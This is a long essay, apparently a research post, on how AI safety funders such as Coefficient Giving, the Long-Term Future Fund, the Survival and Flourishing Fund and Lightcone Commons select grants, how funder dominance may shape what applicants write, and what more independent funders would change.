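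- A colleague had heard rumours about an applicant. Zhang looked into them and found enough to decide against a grant. Problems of this kind included credible evidence of plagiarism, invented data or broken contracts.

A new donor who read only the proposals would probably have missed all of this. In two cases the rationale was misleading, though an expert or a careful reader could have discovered that. In the other two, the problem was not in the proposal.

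Donors can also rely on a decision they only expect another funder to make. Several told one of the fund's managers that they had backed a project because they were confident the fund would back it and they could do so faster. The manager found that the fund had already rejected some of those projects, and doubted that several others would have met its bar. The donors could have avoided this mistake by calling the fund first.

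A missing grant is much weaker evidence against a project when the main funder is short of staff and leaves many proposals unexamined. Suppose that 20 of the same 100 projects are strong and that, of the projects it examines, the main funder backs 80% of the strong ones and 20% of the weak ones. If it examines all 100, 4 strong projects and 64 weak ones go unfunded, so only 6% of the unfunded projects are strong. If it examines half, 14% of the unfunded projects are strong. If it examines a tenth, the figure is 19%, close to the 20% among all the projects.

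In 2023 a manager at the Long-Term Future Fund who also worked at Open Philanthropy estimated that only about 10% of the fund's higher-rated applicants had also applied to Open Philanthropy's programmes. The manager advised against concluding much from Open Philanthropy not having funded a project. Rejection by the Long-Term Future Fund was more informative, because anyone could apply to it at any time. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has since held large open calls, so other donors can probably learn more from its refusals than they could before. But unless they ask, they cannot tell whether it rejected a project or never had time to evaluate it.

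Asking another funder for its reasons often works, but Stein-Perlman noted that they may be partly secret or take too long to explain. He also warned that people sometimes try to mislead grantmakers to get money. By his own account, many of his observations came from reasoning rather than experience. Zhang said the fund did not publish its rejections because some assessments contained private information, writing them up took time, and criticising rejected applicants in public would look like bullying and might discourage others from applying. He also feared that other funders would take the fund's highly subjective judgements too seriously. By August 2023 the fund and one team at Open Philanthropy had been sharing information semi-systematically for about a year, but data protection and the sensitivity of the information made this hard for most applications.

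Sharing opinions in private has drawbacks too. One commenter argued that most of Zhang's cases called for either a public statement or silence. If the scientist's or the acquaintance's opinion spread from funder to funder, other funders would not form their own. The applicant might never hear the criticism, and so could not answer it. Another commenter suggested, as a rule of thumb, that a funder can safely defer to others in a field where most funders check carefully, but should do more checking itself where most of them defer. The rule is sensible, but to follow it, AI safety funders would have to know how much checking the others do.

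### When the other funders are wrong

Adverse selection is an incomplete guide because earlier funders are sometimes wrong, as one of Zhang's own cases shows. He was slightly worried about an applicant's history and tried to investigate, but soon learned that another grantmaker had already funded the project, apparently without the same checks. When he followed up later, he was reasonably sure that none of his worries had come true. He counted the case as an example of how too much caution can be harmful.

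A commenter from Manifund argued that missing a great project is usually worse than backing a bad one. If 100 projects include one worth 1,000, four worth −100 and 95 worth nothing, a funder that backs them all gains 600, and may do better than one that tries to pick the best ten. If there are instead two projects worth 1,000 and three worth −1,000, backing everything loses 1,000, and careful selection matters a lot. The commenter thought the best projects are much better than the worst are bad, and often don't look especially good at first. Their own start-up, the prediction market Manifold, looked "pretty sketchy" when it applied for an early grant, and other funders had turned it down. Bergal later listed Manifold among the Long-Term Future Fund's great grants.

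One success chosen by its founder does not show how often this happens. Another participant objected that a bad grant in this field can do harm as well as waste money, for example by paying for outreach that puts people off or supporting someone careless with dangerous information. Manifund had checked only about 2 of its first 20 or so grants with other funders, mostly because it did not want to bother them. Skipping the check seems reasonable for small research grants with little potential for harm. Checking seems more worthwhile for a large grant to a well-known organisation, or for a project where a bad leader could do damage, because other funders are more likely to have looked at it and a mistake would be more serious.

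### Why claims of indirect impact are the hardest to check

In the 2023 session, one of the fund's managers said that grantmakers seemed to disagree more about some governance work, outreach and forecasting than about technical AI research, because the path to impact was less direct. This was an anecdotal impression, but it is plausible, since nobody can test a claim about what a regulator will do until the regulator has acted, and perhaps not even afterwards.

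*Mo Putera's Quick takes* quotes a grant programme's list of its grantees' achievements, some of which are easier to check than others. One grantee helped to pass a voting reform in Seattle. Anyone can confirm that the reform passed, although other people worked on it too. Another grantee made the Australian government take existential risk from AI more seriously, "estimated from 50th percentile to 60th percentile outcome". That presumably means that the government did better than in 60% of the ways things could have gone, and that without the grantee it would have ended up in the middle. On that reading, an outcome at least that good had a 40% chance of happening without the grant. Even someone who knew everything Australia had done could not tell whether the grantee had made the difference, because nobody can rerun the same years without the grant.

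Training grants are easier to check because they involve many people and a countable result, but small groups still make their effect hard to measure. Suppose a fund pays for 20 people to retrain and 16 of them get AI safety jobs, while 12 of 20 similar applicants it rejected get such jobs anyway. The difference is 20 percentage points, but with groups this small, chance alone quite often produces differences of about 14 points. The same difference would be clear with 100 people in each group. A small fund might need several years of grants to reach that number, and would still have to find out what its rejected applicants had done. It also would not know whether the extra people in the field had reduced any risk.

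Funders seldom collected this kind of evidence. The EA Infrastructure Fund, a sister fund of the Long-Term Future Fund, had no systematic process for classifying past grants as wins or losses, and its evaluation of them was "much more fuzzy", according to Tom (2024), in *EA Infrastructure Fund Ask Us Anything (January 2024)*. The Long-Term Future Fund did look at past results when grantees reapplied, as Zhang's cases show. This is easier for research grants, which produce papers or code that a manager can read, than for grants to influence policy, which may leave only the grantee's own account of what happened.

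This also weakens the evidence about applicants. If no one can tell whether an applicant's earlier projects changed any policy, their track record mostly shows that other people liked the work and that funders paid for it. Each new funder may then treat the previous grant as a sign of quality, though none of them knows whether the work had its intended effect.

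## Does dependence on one funder change what applicants write?

About half of the field's money for 2026 comes through one organisation, and applicants can read its criteria, so many probably write with that organisation in mind. But a funder can't tell from the text alone why proposals share its assumptions and vocabulary.

### Four applicants, one sentence

Suppose Coefficient Giving receives four proposals to train probes that detect deception inside a language model. All four contain the same sentence claiming that the work will make people less likely to lose control of advanced AI.

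- Ana has worried about losing control of AI for years and would run the same project on anyone's money. She applied because she and the funder already agreed. This is selection.
- Ben worked on image recognition until he read the funder's call and the arguments behind it. They convinced him, and he changed his research. This is sincere adaptation.
- Carla has trained probes for three years because she wants to know how language models work. She added the sentence and changed nothing else. This is relabelling.
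- Dev thinks his probes will never work outside the lab. He wrote the sentence anyway, because he thought an honest one would lose. This is inflation.

If the funder is right about the risks, Ben is a success. Carla's relabelling does little harm if her project is good, but the funder may think its call drew a new person into the field when it only changed how she describes her work. Dev misleads the funder about what it is buying. Ana misleads nobody, but the funder can't learn from her proposal about the people who read the call, disagreed with its premises and never applied.

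An applicant who writes the same sentence on five forms may come to believe it, and most people who exaggerate probably believe much of what they write.

The differences also matter because funders learn from applicants. If 20 applicants name loss of control as the greatest danger, a grantmaker might count 20 informed opinions. But if 15 of them named it because the call for proposals did, only five were giving their own opinion and the rest were repeating the grantmaker's.

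### How a call reaches into a proposal

In its 2025 technical call, Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, starred 8 of its 21 topics and marked 3 with daggers. It encouraged people considering several areas to avoid the daggered ones and ideally choose a starred one. It expected to fund some research outside the list but gave priority to proposals within it.

An applicant with a probe project could follow this advice without changing the experiment. The project fits best under activation monitoring, the unstarred area for research on how well probes work as monitors. But the starred area on practical applications of interpretability also mentions probing, so adding a paragraph about a realistic task might be enough to move the proposal there. If the applicant then carries out that task, the relabelling becomes adaptation, and the funder gets some of the practical work it wanted.

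A funder can influence people long before they apply. A commenter on *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving* uses the technical call to help people who want to enter the field decide which experiments to try and which skills to learn. By the time these people apply, their skills and experience will probably already fit the call.

In the governance call, Coefficient Giving told applicants that knowing the broad perspective behind its AI grants would probably improve their odds, and suggested some reading. It also said it expected many strong applicants to disagree significantly with most of its AI staff, who also disagree with each other.

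This is fair advice, and publishing it helps outsiders most, because people in the funder's network already know it. An applicant can also understand a perspective without sharing it. But the first form took about an hour, and applicants who didn't share the funder's premises had to use some of that time to defend their own, which left less for their project. Coefficient Giving does not seem to have published how often it funds people who disagree with it, so nobody outside can tell how well the assurance held up.

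The call also excluded governance work that was not likely to have major relevance to global catastrophic risks. A researcher who studies how regulators deal with discriminatory hiring software would therefore have to put the lessons for catastrophic risk first. Those lessons might be real, but the researcher would have had little reason to write about them without the call.

Established organisations face pressure towards continuity. Coefficient Giving set a higher standard for general support, which a group can spend as it likes, and expected the group's plans to align closely with its earlier successes. Groups whose plans had changed were better off applying for a project grant. The rule makes sense because a good record is weak evidence about a different kind of work, but it also gives groups a reason to present a new direction as a continuation of the old one.

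### Conversations for some, silence for others

Applicants who pass the first stage get help with their proposal. Hazell, the former Coefficient Giving grantmaker, said he could comment on the theory of change, ask for a larger budget for one part and a smaller one for another, make the second half of a grant conditional on milestones, suggest a hire, or push for a more ambitious plan. By the time senior staff approve the grant, the rationale may be partly the grantmaker's own work.

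Revising a proposal with the funder often improves the project. But if the final rationale matches the funder's strategy, senior staff can infer little from that about what the applicant thought at the start. The funder could easily keep the first version and show senior staff both the first and the last.

Most people rejected at the first stage of the governance call got no explanation. In the technical call, some applicants received a "revise and resubmit" answer, and the form stayed open for three more months so they could try again. Coefficient Giving also recommended that its existing grantees contact their grant investigator directly instead of filling in the governance form. Existing grantees can therefore discuss their ideas with the funder, while new applicants, who have the most to learn, usually get only a yes or a no.

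Rejected applicants can still look at the funder's grants, but they may draw the wrong lesson. Suppose 60 of 100 proposals mention a fashionable topic and 40 don't, and the funder backs a fifth of each group. Its public list then has 12 grants that mention the topic and 8 that don't. The topic made no difference, but an applicant who sees only the list may conclude that it helps. If 75 of 100 proposals mention it the next year, and the funder again backs a fifth of each group, the list will look even more one-sided. Coefficient Giving's public lists are also incomplete, so applicants who copy from them see only some of its grants.

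People can misread a rejection as well. A former Long-Term Future Fund grantee gave the example of a project that the fund turns down because a better version might come along. Someone planning the better version hears about the rejection, decides that funders don't want this kind of work, and never applies.

### Why one large funder produces one style

Coefficient Giving's expected giving for 2026 is roughly four times the estimate for the OpenAI Foundation and five times the estimate for Longview. If the benefit of learning a funder's preferences is proportional to its budget, an hour spent on Coefficient Giving is as useful as four hours on the next largest funder. In 2025 the ratio was nearly seven to one. Longview did not have an application process, according to *An Opinionated Review of Many AI Safety Funders (with recommendations)*. Almost everyone who makes this calculation will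 learn to write in the same style, whereas several equally large funders with different interests would give applicants a reason to write for different funders.

The size of one funder may not be the whole explanation, though. The ARM Fund, another AI safety funder, says in *Our grantmaking process* that it is most excited about projects with a clear theory of change, though it will fund a vaguer or less direct case if the project is good enough. AI safety grantmakers read many of the same essays and have sometimes worked for the same employers. If they all like the same kind of argument, applicants could keep writing this way even if Coefficient Giving's share of the money fell sharply.

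A dominant funder may even discourage exaggeration, because an applicant who needs a renewal in two years will probably face an investigator who remembers the original claims. With ten unconnected funders, someone who had exaggerated to one could try the next. But a dominant funder discourages exaggeration only of claims the investigator can check, so the safest effects to exaggerate are distant ones that depend on what other people do.

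This is one reason the style can favour indirect impact. Suppose a better probe would cut the share of deceptive answers that a monitor misses from 10% to 8%. The investigator can check that within two years. But the governance call's first criterion was the theory of change, and two percentage points sound small beside a global catastrophe. An applicant can make the impact sound larger by adding that the results will inform regulators, attract academics and train two future safety researchers. Applicants can make these claims about almost any project, and few investigators can test them before the renewal.

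Coefficient Giving also looked for governance research with important implications for strategy or policy, even if that was not the project's main purpose. Applicants who read this will probably add a paragraph about policy. That paragraph fits in a think tank's proposal, but it may be an afterthought in one from a legal historian or a computer scientist.

The technical call created the opposite incentive, because the funder had already named the experiments it wanted and explained why they mattered. The *Opinionated Review* argues that the academics Open Philanthropy funded often chose next steps that looked reasonable, without a theory of change that worked back from a good outcome. It also accuses the funder of relying too much on signs of merit that are easy to read, and of missing strange but valuable projects. If this is right, technical applicants needed good credentials and a tractable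 experiment rather than a grand story about impact. Dependence on one funder could therefore push governance applicants towards claims of indirect impact and technical applicants towards work that is easy to assess.

### What people in AI safety report

Hazell expected some people to try to fool him because he could direct money. He wrote that this was far less of a problem than he had feared, and that the vast majority of people he dealt with were relatively honest and well-intentioned, although grifters did exist. Because he had spent two and a half years on the governance team, this is reasonable evidence that outright deception was uncommon there. But he could report only the deception he noticed, he was encouraging readers to become grantmakers, and he would not have seen Carla's kind of relabelling as deception.

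A critic who had three calls with Coefficient Giving staff raised a different problem in a comment on *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving*. Most people who talk to the funder want money for something specific, so these conversations are a poor way to learn what they really think. The critic also thought that many researchers who expect alignment to be very hard are bad at describing the mainstream experimental approach in terms its supporters would accept, so grantmakers probably give their views too little weight. On this account, people who disagree with the funder are penalised for not using its terms as well as for their views. The critic had already criticised nearly all the AI safety grantmakers in a post, probably the *Opinionated Review*, so the comment and the post are best counted as one opinion.

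The best-supported effect is sincere adaptation. Mendel reports that Jason Gross and Rajashree Agrawal, the founders he encouraged to think bigger, say they would have been very unlikely to set such ambitious goals without his first grant. One of Mendel's colleagues wrote that he had funded dozens of projects by capable researchers, many of whom would not otherwise have worked on AI safety. Both accounts come from the funder's side, and nobody has checked how many of those researchers changed their work rather than only its description.

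Some of the pressure may be unstated. Habryka, the head of Lightcone, argued in a comment that Open Philanthropy would never ask grantees outright to avoid controversy or unwelcome associations, but that those who failed to take the hint would get less money over time. He warned that he was speculating about behaviour that is hard to see from outside, and he had lost funding himself. He also had the impression that Open Philanthropy had pushed FAR.AI away from intellectual work it considered important and towards bringing new people into the field. If so, this would be a clear case of a funder steering a group towards indirect impact. But the account is second-hand, and Habryka thought FAR.AI depended on Open Philanthropy less than others did.

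An employee on Open Philanthropy's AI governance team, speaking in a personal capacity, gave a milder description. The employee said that people, including some without a grant, often asked staff what they thought of a plan, and staff told them if they thought it would be counterproductive. Both accounts could be accurate, because a grantmaker may see a remark as one opinion among many while a grantee whose salary depends on the grantmaker sees it as an instruction.

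In *lukeprog's quick takes*, Muehlhauser tried to show in late 2024 that Open Philanthropy's money did not silence people. He posted a colleague's collection of examples of Open Philanthropy's staff and grantees criticising leading AI companies. After a reader questioned the inclusion of one journalist, the colleague found that two journalists were there by mistake, because Open Philanthropy had not funded their publication. The other examples show that some grantees felt free to criticise the companies in public. But grantees depend on Open Philanthropy and its donor for income, so criticism of those two would be a better test. In the same discussion, a critic agreed that Open Philanthropy was happy to work with people who were highly critical of it, but guessed that Good Ventures was much less so.

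A commenter in that discussion argued that when such a large donor is closed to some kind of work, it should say so clearly, because people make career decisions on that basis. Someone who learns that the donor will not fund the work they care about may take an ordinary job and donate instead. Studies of proposals will miss this selection effect because that person never writes one.

No survey seems to have asked AI safety applicants whether they change what they write to suit a funder, and applicants have a reason to keep quiet. The former grantee who gave the example of the misread rejection wrote that several others had privately described bad experiences with the Long-Term Future Fund, and that at least one had drafted a post but did not feel comfortable publishing it. Their complaints were mostly about slow and uncertain decisions, and applicants would probably be even less willing to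 admit to exaggerating in their applications.

### Exaggeration in other fields

Exaggeration also happens where the funder is not dominant, or at least where nobody blames its dominance for it. In *What I didn’t expect about being a funder*, James, a grantmaker whose work includes animal advocacy, writes that within about a month of starting the job he noticed that people wanted to catch up with him, agreed with him more often and laughed more at his jokes. He suspected that they often did this without thinking, and admitted that he had done the same when he ran non-profits.

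James cuts almost all the goals that groups send him by at least half before he considers how valuable they are. He blames over-optimism more than dishonesty. But if applicants know about the discount, honest ones can lose out. A group that expects to persuade ten companies and says so gets credit for five, and would have to promise 20 to get credit for ten. A funder can avoid this by basing each group's discount on how accurate its last predictions were. James already does something similar by trusting groups more when they tell him their bad news.

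The best-known research on the subject comes from universities. Chubb and Watermeyer, in *Artifice or integrity in the marketization of research impact* (2017), studied the statements about future impact that academics in Britain and Australia had to include in grant applications. They interviewed 50 senior academics at one research-intensive university in each country, according to Times Higher Education's *Academics ‘regularly lie to get research grants’* (2016).

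Several academics said that writing about the impact of their research in grant applications could feel like creating "falsehoods" and "untruths", especially when the impact was not immediately apparent. Others called the predictions "charades" or "illusions", according to *Academics admit having to embellish possible impact of research to get grants*. *Impact sensationalism* (2016), by the same two researchers, concluded that having to describe an impact that is not obvious can lead academics to embellish and make up stories.

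The magazine's headline goes further than the interviews support. They show how some senior academics felt about the statements, but nobody compared the statements with what happened afterwards, and interviews with 50 people at two universities aren't enough to estimate how many applicants lie. An academic who calls the exercise a charade may have written something vague and harmless.

The funders had doubts about the statements too. LSE Impact Blog's *Works of fiction* (2020) reports that UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of research in Britain, announced in 2020 that it was suspending the impact requirement in its grant proposals. The post points out that an impact statement is a guess at the application stage, so reviewers are judging guesses. It adds that reviewers at the United States National Science Foundation reportedly often make random judgements when they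 assess the "broader impacts" of proposals. An introduction to an essay by Benneworth and Olmos Peñuela quotes a funder, apparently UKRI, as saying that in most cases the information did not help it make better decisions. Benneworth and Olmos Peñuela argued instead that impact statements can be meaningful, and proposed a framework for assessing them.

The main parallel with AI safety is the conditions under which people embellish. The academics felt the most strain when a funder demanded an account of impact and the honest answer was unclear. Much AI safety research is in the same position. An interpretability researcher may not know whether the work will reduce any risk, but an assessor may still want an answer.

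Two differences weaken the comparison. If UKRI's reviewers mostly could not use the statements, academics had little to gain or lose by exaggerating. Coefficient Giving's staff put the theory of change at the top of their list, and an investigator may discuss it with the applicant for weeks, so exaggerating can help an applicant more there but is also more likely to be noticed. The applicants' motives also differ. Many of the academics wanted money for research they valued for its own sake and saw impact as an outside demand. Many AI safety researchers entered the field to reduce the risk, so they probably believe more of what they write, though they may also be more prone to overrate their own work.

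The interviews also cannot separate the effect of depending on one funder from the effect of having to write about impact at all. They are good evidence that applicants embellish when a competition asks them for an uncertain prediction, but they give little reason to think applicants would stop if the same money came from ten funders who all asked the same question.

### Steering is part of a funder's job

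A funder with a view about which risks matter should want to influence what people work on. Coefficient Giving aimed its technical call at both experts and people who had barely thought about the topics, and said it had seen many researchers move into safety and do valuable work. If the call succeeds, more researchers will move into the field. It would be odd to criticise the funder for this while also complaining that too few people work on AI safety. A public list of topics is also more honest than secret preferences, which only well-connected applicants can discover.

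This is a good answer to the complaint that the funder influences research, but it covers adaptation better than the other three effects. Relabelling means the funder redirected fewer people than it thinks, inflation means it is paying for something it will not get, and selection gives it a one-sided picture of what capable people believe.

Even when applicants sincerely adapt to a funder's priorities, the results depend on the funder's judgement, and the topics in the technical call leaned towards what its evaluators already knew. If a funder with a tenth of the money leaves out something important, researchers can apply elsewhere, but if the funder has half the money, many will drop the subject in good faith. Some will later write proposals that seem to confirm that the funder chose well.

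A funder can reduce this risk by specifying the work it wants without requiring applicants to share its reasons. For example, it could ask for tests of monitoring systems and accept a good proposal from someone who thinks loss of control is unlikely but cares about fraud. It could also ask applicants where they disagree with the call and promise not to score the answer. Some applicants would still write what they thought the funder wanted, but the funder would learn more than it does when agreement is the easiest thing to write.

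### Comparing one applicant's proposals

The most direct test would be to compare proposals that the same applicant sent to different funders in the same year. Raters who did not know which funder received which version would record the planned experiments, the danger named in each proposal, and the strength of its claims about impact. After the funders had decided, independent researchers would ask applicants in confidence what they would do with the same money and no conditions, and how likely they thought the promised effects were. The table lists what each explanation predicts.

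| Explanation | The two proposals | Work the applicant would do with unconditional money | Confidence in the promised effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Nearly the same | The same project, planned before the call | As high as the proposals suggest |
| Sincere adaptation | Nearly the same | The same project, but different from work before the call | As high as the proposals suggest |
| Relabelling | Same experiments, different purposes | The same project, for the applicant's own reasons | Depends on the purpose named |
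| Inflation | Stronger claims to the funder that rewards them | May be the same project or another | Lower than the proposals suggest |

Finding enough pairs would be hard. A Long-Term Future Fund manager guessed in 2023 that only about 10% of the fund's higher-rated applicants also applied to Open Philanthropy. At that rate, 400 such applicants would give 40 pairs. With 40 pairs, a study would have an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of about 0.44 standard deviations, and would often miss smaller ones. With 200 pairs, it would have the same chance of detecting a difference of about 0.2. The overlap may be larger now that Coefficient Giving has held large open calls. Manifund posts proposals publicly, including many that nobody has funded, so researchers could get one proposal from some pairs without asking a funder.

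Funders' application forms also differ in their questions and length limits, so a stronger claim in one proposal may only reflect a more leading question. Raters should compare answers to similar questions, or ask applicants to write one extra page under the same instructions for both funders.

The comparison would show whether applicants tailor their proposals, but not whether dependence makes them do it. To test the second, researchers need a case where dependence changed. Good Ventures stopped funding work on digital minds in 2024 and reopened to it in October 2025. Researchers could collect what digital minds groups published about themselves before, during and after the gap, and compare it with what groups whose funding did not change published over the same period. If a group removed the words "digital minds" but kept publishing the same research, it was relabelling its work. If it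 moved its staff to other projects, it had either adapted to the funder's priorities or run out of money, and only its staff could say which. There were few such groups, so the result would be closer to a set of case studies than a measurement.

Coefficient Giving could run a cleaner experiment itself. In its next open call, it could send its recommended reading and its advice to know its perspective to a random half of the people who start the form, and send the other half only the list of topics. Any difference between the two groups' proposals would measure the effect of this guidance. If the guidance improves people's odds, as Coefficient Giving expects, withholding it would be unfair, so the funder should score both groups without knowing who received it and send everyone the reading before they write full proposals.

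## What would more funders change?

When half the money depends on one organisation's judgement, an applicant it rejects has few other places to apply. More funders would give each project more chances to be funded, and the field would gain more if those funders judged projects independently.

### A model with 100 projects

Suppose 100 projects need money and 10 of them are strong. A busy funder backs 40% of the strong projects and 10% of the weak ones, so it funds 4 strong projects and 9 weak ones, and the other 6 strong projects get nothing.

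Now suppose there are three such funders. Each judges every project separately, and any one of them can pay for a project alone. A strong project goes unfunded only if all three reject it. The chance of that is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%, so together they fund about 8 of the 10 strong projects. But weak projects also get three chances. All three funders reject a weak project 73% of the time, so about 24 of the 90 get money.

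If the three funders all follow one adviser, they choose the same 13 projects that a single funder would have chosen. Those projects may each receive more money, but the six neglected ones still get no funding.

Some of the gain from three independent funders comes from spending more, which a single funder could also do by lowering its bar. To separate the two effects, suppose each funder scores every project, with errors that follow a bell curve. A single funder that lowered its bar until it backed 24 weak projects would also back 6.6 strong ones. Three independent funders back 7.8 strong ones, so about a third of their gain comes from independent judgement.

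Independent opinions are more useful when funders combine them. The table also includes two ways of doing this, requiring two of the three funders to agree and averaging their scores.

| Who decides | Strong projects backed (of 10) | Weak projects backed (of 90) | Share of backed projects that are strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One funder | 4.0 | 9.0 | 31% |
| Three funders following one adviser | 4.0 | 9.0 | 31% |
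| One funder with a lower bar | 6.6 | 24.4 | 21% |
| Three independent funders, any one can pay | 7.8 | 24.4 | 24% |
| Three independent funders, two must agree | 3.5 | 2.5 | 58% |
| Three independent funders averaging their scores | 6.9 | 9.0 | 43% |

Suppose the three funders averaged their scores and backed 24 weak projects, as many as a single funder would. They would find 8.8 of the strong projects, nearly twice as many as the single funder.

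When any funder can pay for a project alone, the most optimistic one decides whether it gets funded. This is called the unilateralist's curse, and it can happen even when every funder is careful and honest. Suppose one of the 100 projects would do real damage, perhaps by publishing something that helps attackers, and each funder has an independent 10% chance of mistaking it for a good one. The chance that it gets funded is 10% with one funder, 27% with three and 65% with ten. The more cautious funders can't stop it, because they can only withhold their own money. If two of three funders had to agree, the chance would be under 3%.

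Ordinary weak projects mostly waste money, so the curse is milder for them. If each strong project adds ten units of value and each weak one subtracts one, the total is 31 with one funder, 54 with three and 56 with four, then falls to 41 with ten. The numbers are invented, but they suggest that a few independent funders would bring most of the benefit, and that an agreement rule makes sense mainly where a project could do harm.

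Results from one small programme hint that good projects go unfunded. The platform grantmaking.ai, part of Manifund, received 581 applications for its first $1 million, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. Its reviewers endorsed 91, and the money covered 33 of them. At the same average grant of about $30,000, funding the other 58 would have cost less than $2 million. An endorsement is only a reviewer's opinion, though, and some of the 58 may have found money elsewhere.

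### Coefficient Giving's own case for more funders

Staff at Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, admitted in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) that they had been slow to act on the view that advances in AI were making technical safety work more worthwhile. They were glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had already been making independent grants in that area. That fund has about one full-time employee, so it could fill only part of the gap. Still, this is the clearest real case of what the model predicts, and it rests on an admission that was unflattering to the staff who made it.

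The essay gave three other reasons for wanting more funders, one of which is that Good Ventures declines some opportunities that the staff think are outstanding. In the model, a project that the main donor has ruled out has no chance of funding, however many advisers serve that donor.

Policy groups also need donors with particular backgrounds. A right-of-centre group benefits from donors known to be right-of-centre, and a group working on European policy benefits from European donors. A second donor with the right background can help such a group more than a larger grant from its first donor.

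The last reason was that the whole field was short of money. The staff estimated that philanthropists gave about 20 times as much to limit climate change in 2023 as to AI safety in 2024. That comparison is weak evidence of how much more money AI safety groups could use well, and giving to AI safety has risen steeply since then.

For these reasons, the staff concluded that they could typically point outside donors to grants 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal grants in AI safety. They did not publish a calculation. Part of the multiple may arise because many of the best grantees want less than half of their money from any one source, so a dollar from another donor can allow about a dollar more from Good Ventures.

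Whether this helps depends on what Good Ventures would otherwise have done with its matching dollar. Suppose a grantee does twice as much good per dollar as Good Ventures' marginal grant. An outside dollar produces 2 units of good. The matching dollar produces another 2, but the marginal grant loses a dollar that would have produced 1. The donor has therefore added 3 units, which is within the claimed range. If the grantee is only as good as the marginal grant, the match adds nothing and the donor adds 1 unit.

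Coefficient Giving also had an interest in the claim, because the essay invited anyone giving at least $250,000 a year to use Coefficient Giving's advice. Donors who take that advice still choose mostly among projects its staff found. The staff seem to have understood this, since they praised Longview and the Tactical Opportunities Fund as independent advisers and offered to introduce donors to them.

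### The Survival and Flourishing Fund: combining many opinions

The oldest large alternative is the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which allocates money through a procedure called the S-process. It works roughly like this:

1. A group applies. To be sure of a place in the round, it has to win a Speculation Grant, a quick grant that any one of about 40 people can approve from a personal budget of $400,000 to $500,000.
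2. Part-time evaluators, called recommenders, read the applications.
3. For each organisation, each recommender draws a curve showing how much good the next dollar would do at every level of funding.
4. Software takes the recommenders in turn, and each one's next dollars go wherever that recommender's curves rate them highest, given what the others have already contributed.
5. The funders also enter their own estimates, and the final amounts follow from both sets of numbers.

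Suppose two recommenders, Ada and Bo, each have $100,000 to allocate in blocks of $50,000. Ada rates the first block for group X at 9, the first block for Y at 6 and a second block for X at 4. Bo rates the first block for Y at 8 and the first block for Z at 7. Ada goes first and gives to X, and Bo gives to Y. Because Y now has its first block, Ada gives X a second one, and Bo then gives to Z. If neither had seen the other's choices, both would have funded Y's first block, and X would have received half as much.

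Z was funded because one recommender liked it. The S-process is therefore close to the version of the model in which any one person can approve a grant, except that recommenders can see one another's choices and avoid paying twice. Other donors can also use the results. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists grants that the recommenders would have made if Jaan Tallinn had been giving more money.

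In 2026, when Moskovitz joined Tallinn, the main round came to $63 million, more than twice the top of the fund's $14 million to $28 million estimate. Tallinn's share stayed at about $34 million, so Moskovitz's money added to Tallinn's rather than replacing it. Total money rose 84%, but the number of grants rose only 31%, to 115, and the average grant grew from about $390,000 to about $550,000. We would expect this from the model when a second donor relies on the same evaluators, but it is not proof, because the recommenders and applicants also changed between the two years.

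The two donors can still disagree within the system. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists a 2026 grant to a conference on applied category theory, a branch of mathematics, with $4,000 from Tallinn and $26,000 from Moskovitz.

The round had separate panels with different values. The Survival and Flourishing Fund said it planned to have six recommenders on the main track and smaller groups on a Freedom Track and a Fairness Track. It expected the Freedom Track to allocate $2 million to $4 million, but that track allocated $31.22 million, more than the other two combined. A further $10.40 million was attributed to a "Synthetic Mean Recommender", presumably an average of the recommenders' estimates. If so, about a sixth of the money was allocated by something like the averaging rule in the model, and most of the rest still depended on individual recommenders championing a grant.

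The weak point is how little time recommenders have. Zvi (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI and has been a recommender four times, describes the problem in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*. The fund allots each recommender 30 hours, and the 2026 round had more than 200 applications even after filtering, which leaves less than nine minutes for each. He has consistently spent more than the allotted time, sometimes several times more, and still felt he had too little. He thought the process was clearly breaking down, though his overall opinion of it remained positive.

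If twelve recommenders worked 30 hours each, they would have allocated about $175,000 per hour. Even at three times the hours, they would have allocated about $58,000 per hour, twice the earlier estimate for Coefficient Giving's technical team in 2025. These figures exclude the hours of the people who award Speculation Grants. It is still hard to see how a recommender could test a technical claim at that pace, so the S-process gets its accuracy from combining many quick opinions.

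The fund also had trouble with grants that one person likes and another thinks harmful. Its chief executive said in September that the process had confused people and delayed decisions, and that the organisation had not facilitated some grants its evaluators recommended. It asked nine outside organisations, including the Center for AI Safety and FAR.AI, for non-binding opinions (positive, negative or abstaining) on 30 to 35 disputed grants. This was sensible, since checking 30 grants a second time takes far less work than checking 200, but the advice came late in a process that took more than five months from the application deadline to the announcement.

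### Lightcone Commons: letting funders choose their judges

Lightcone Commons uses a version of the same method, with changes meant to save time. Applicants answer four questions. Evaluators can ignore applications outside their field, and the platform has imported applications from grantmaking.ai, Manifund and the Long-Term Future Fund.

Funders rank evaluators the way evaluators rank projects. A funder might give the first $1 million to the evaluator it trusts most, then divide the next million between two others. When several funders want the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their budgets. If one has $3 million, another has $1 million, and both want a project to receive up to $200,000, they pay $150,000 and $50,000.

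A funder who brings a trusted evaluator can finish a round in two or three hours. The platform suggests about 10 hours for choosing among unfamiliar evaluators and 50 for judging projects directly. Busy donors can therefore take part, but most of them will choose evaluators largely by reputation.

Nobody on the platform can block another funder's grant, so a cautious evaluator can only try to persuade the others. Funders can read nearly all the evaluations before committing money, which may prevent some mistakes. But the platform is still exposed to the unilateralist's curse because it lets people with different views fund different things.

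Evaluators earn 2% of the money given on their advice. On $45 million, that would be $900,000 if everyone paid the full fee, or an average of $60,000 for each of the 15 confirmed evaluators. The fee pays for serious work, but evaluators earn less if they conclude that most of the money should wait for better projects.

Lightcone Commons aimed to announce its first recommendations around 23 October 2026. By 1 November it had published no list of grantees, and only the prediction market Manifold had said publicly that it would receive a grant, of $275,000. Outsiders can't yet tell whether Lightcone Commons' choices differ from those of the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

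Some overlap seems likely. Tallinn and Moskovitz fund both systems. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) names nine recommenders, two of whom, Zvi and Nate Soares, also evaluate for Lightcone Commons. In the model, the two systems together probably count as more than one independent funder but fewer than two.

### Manifund: giving individuals their own budgets

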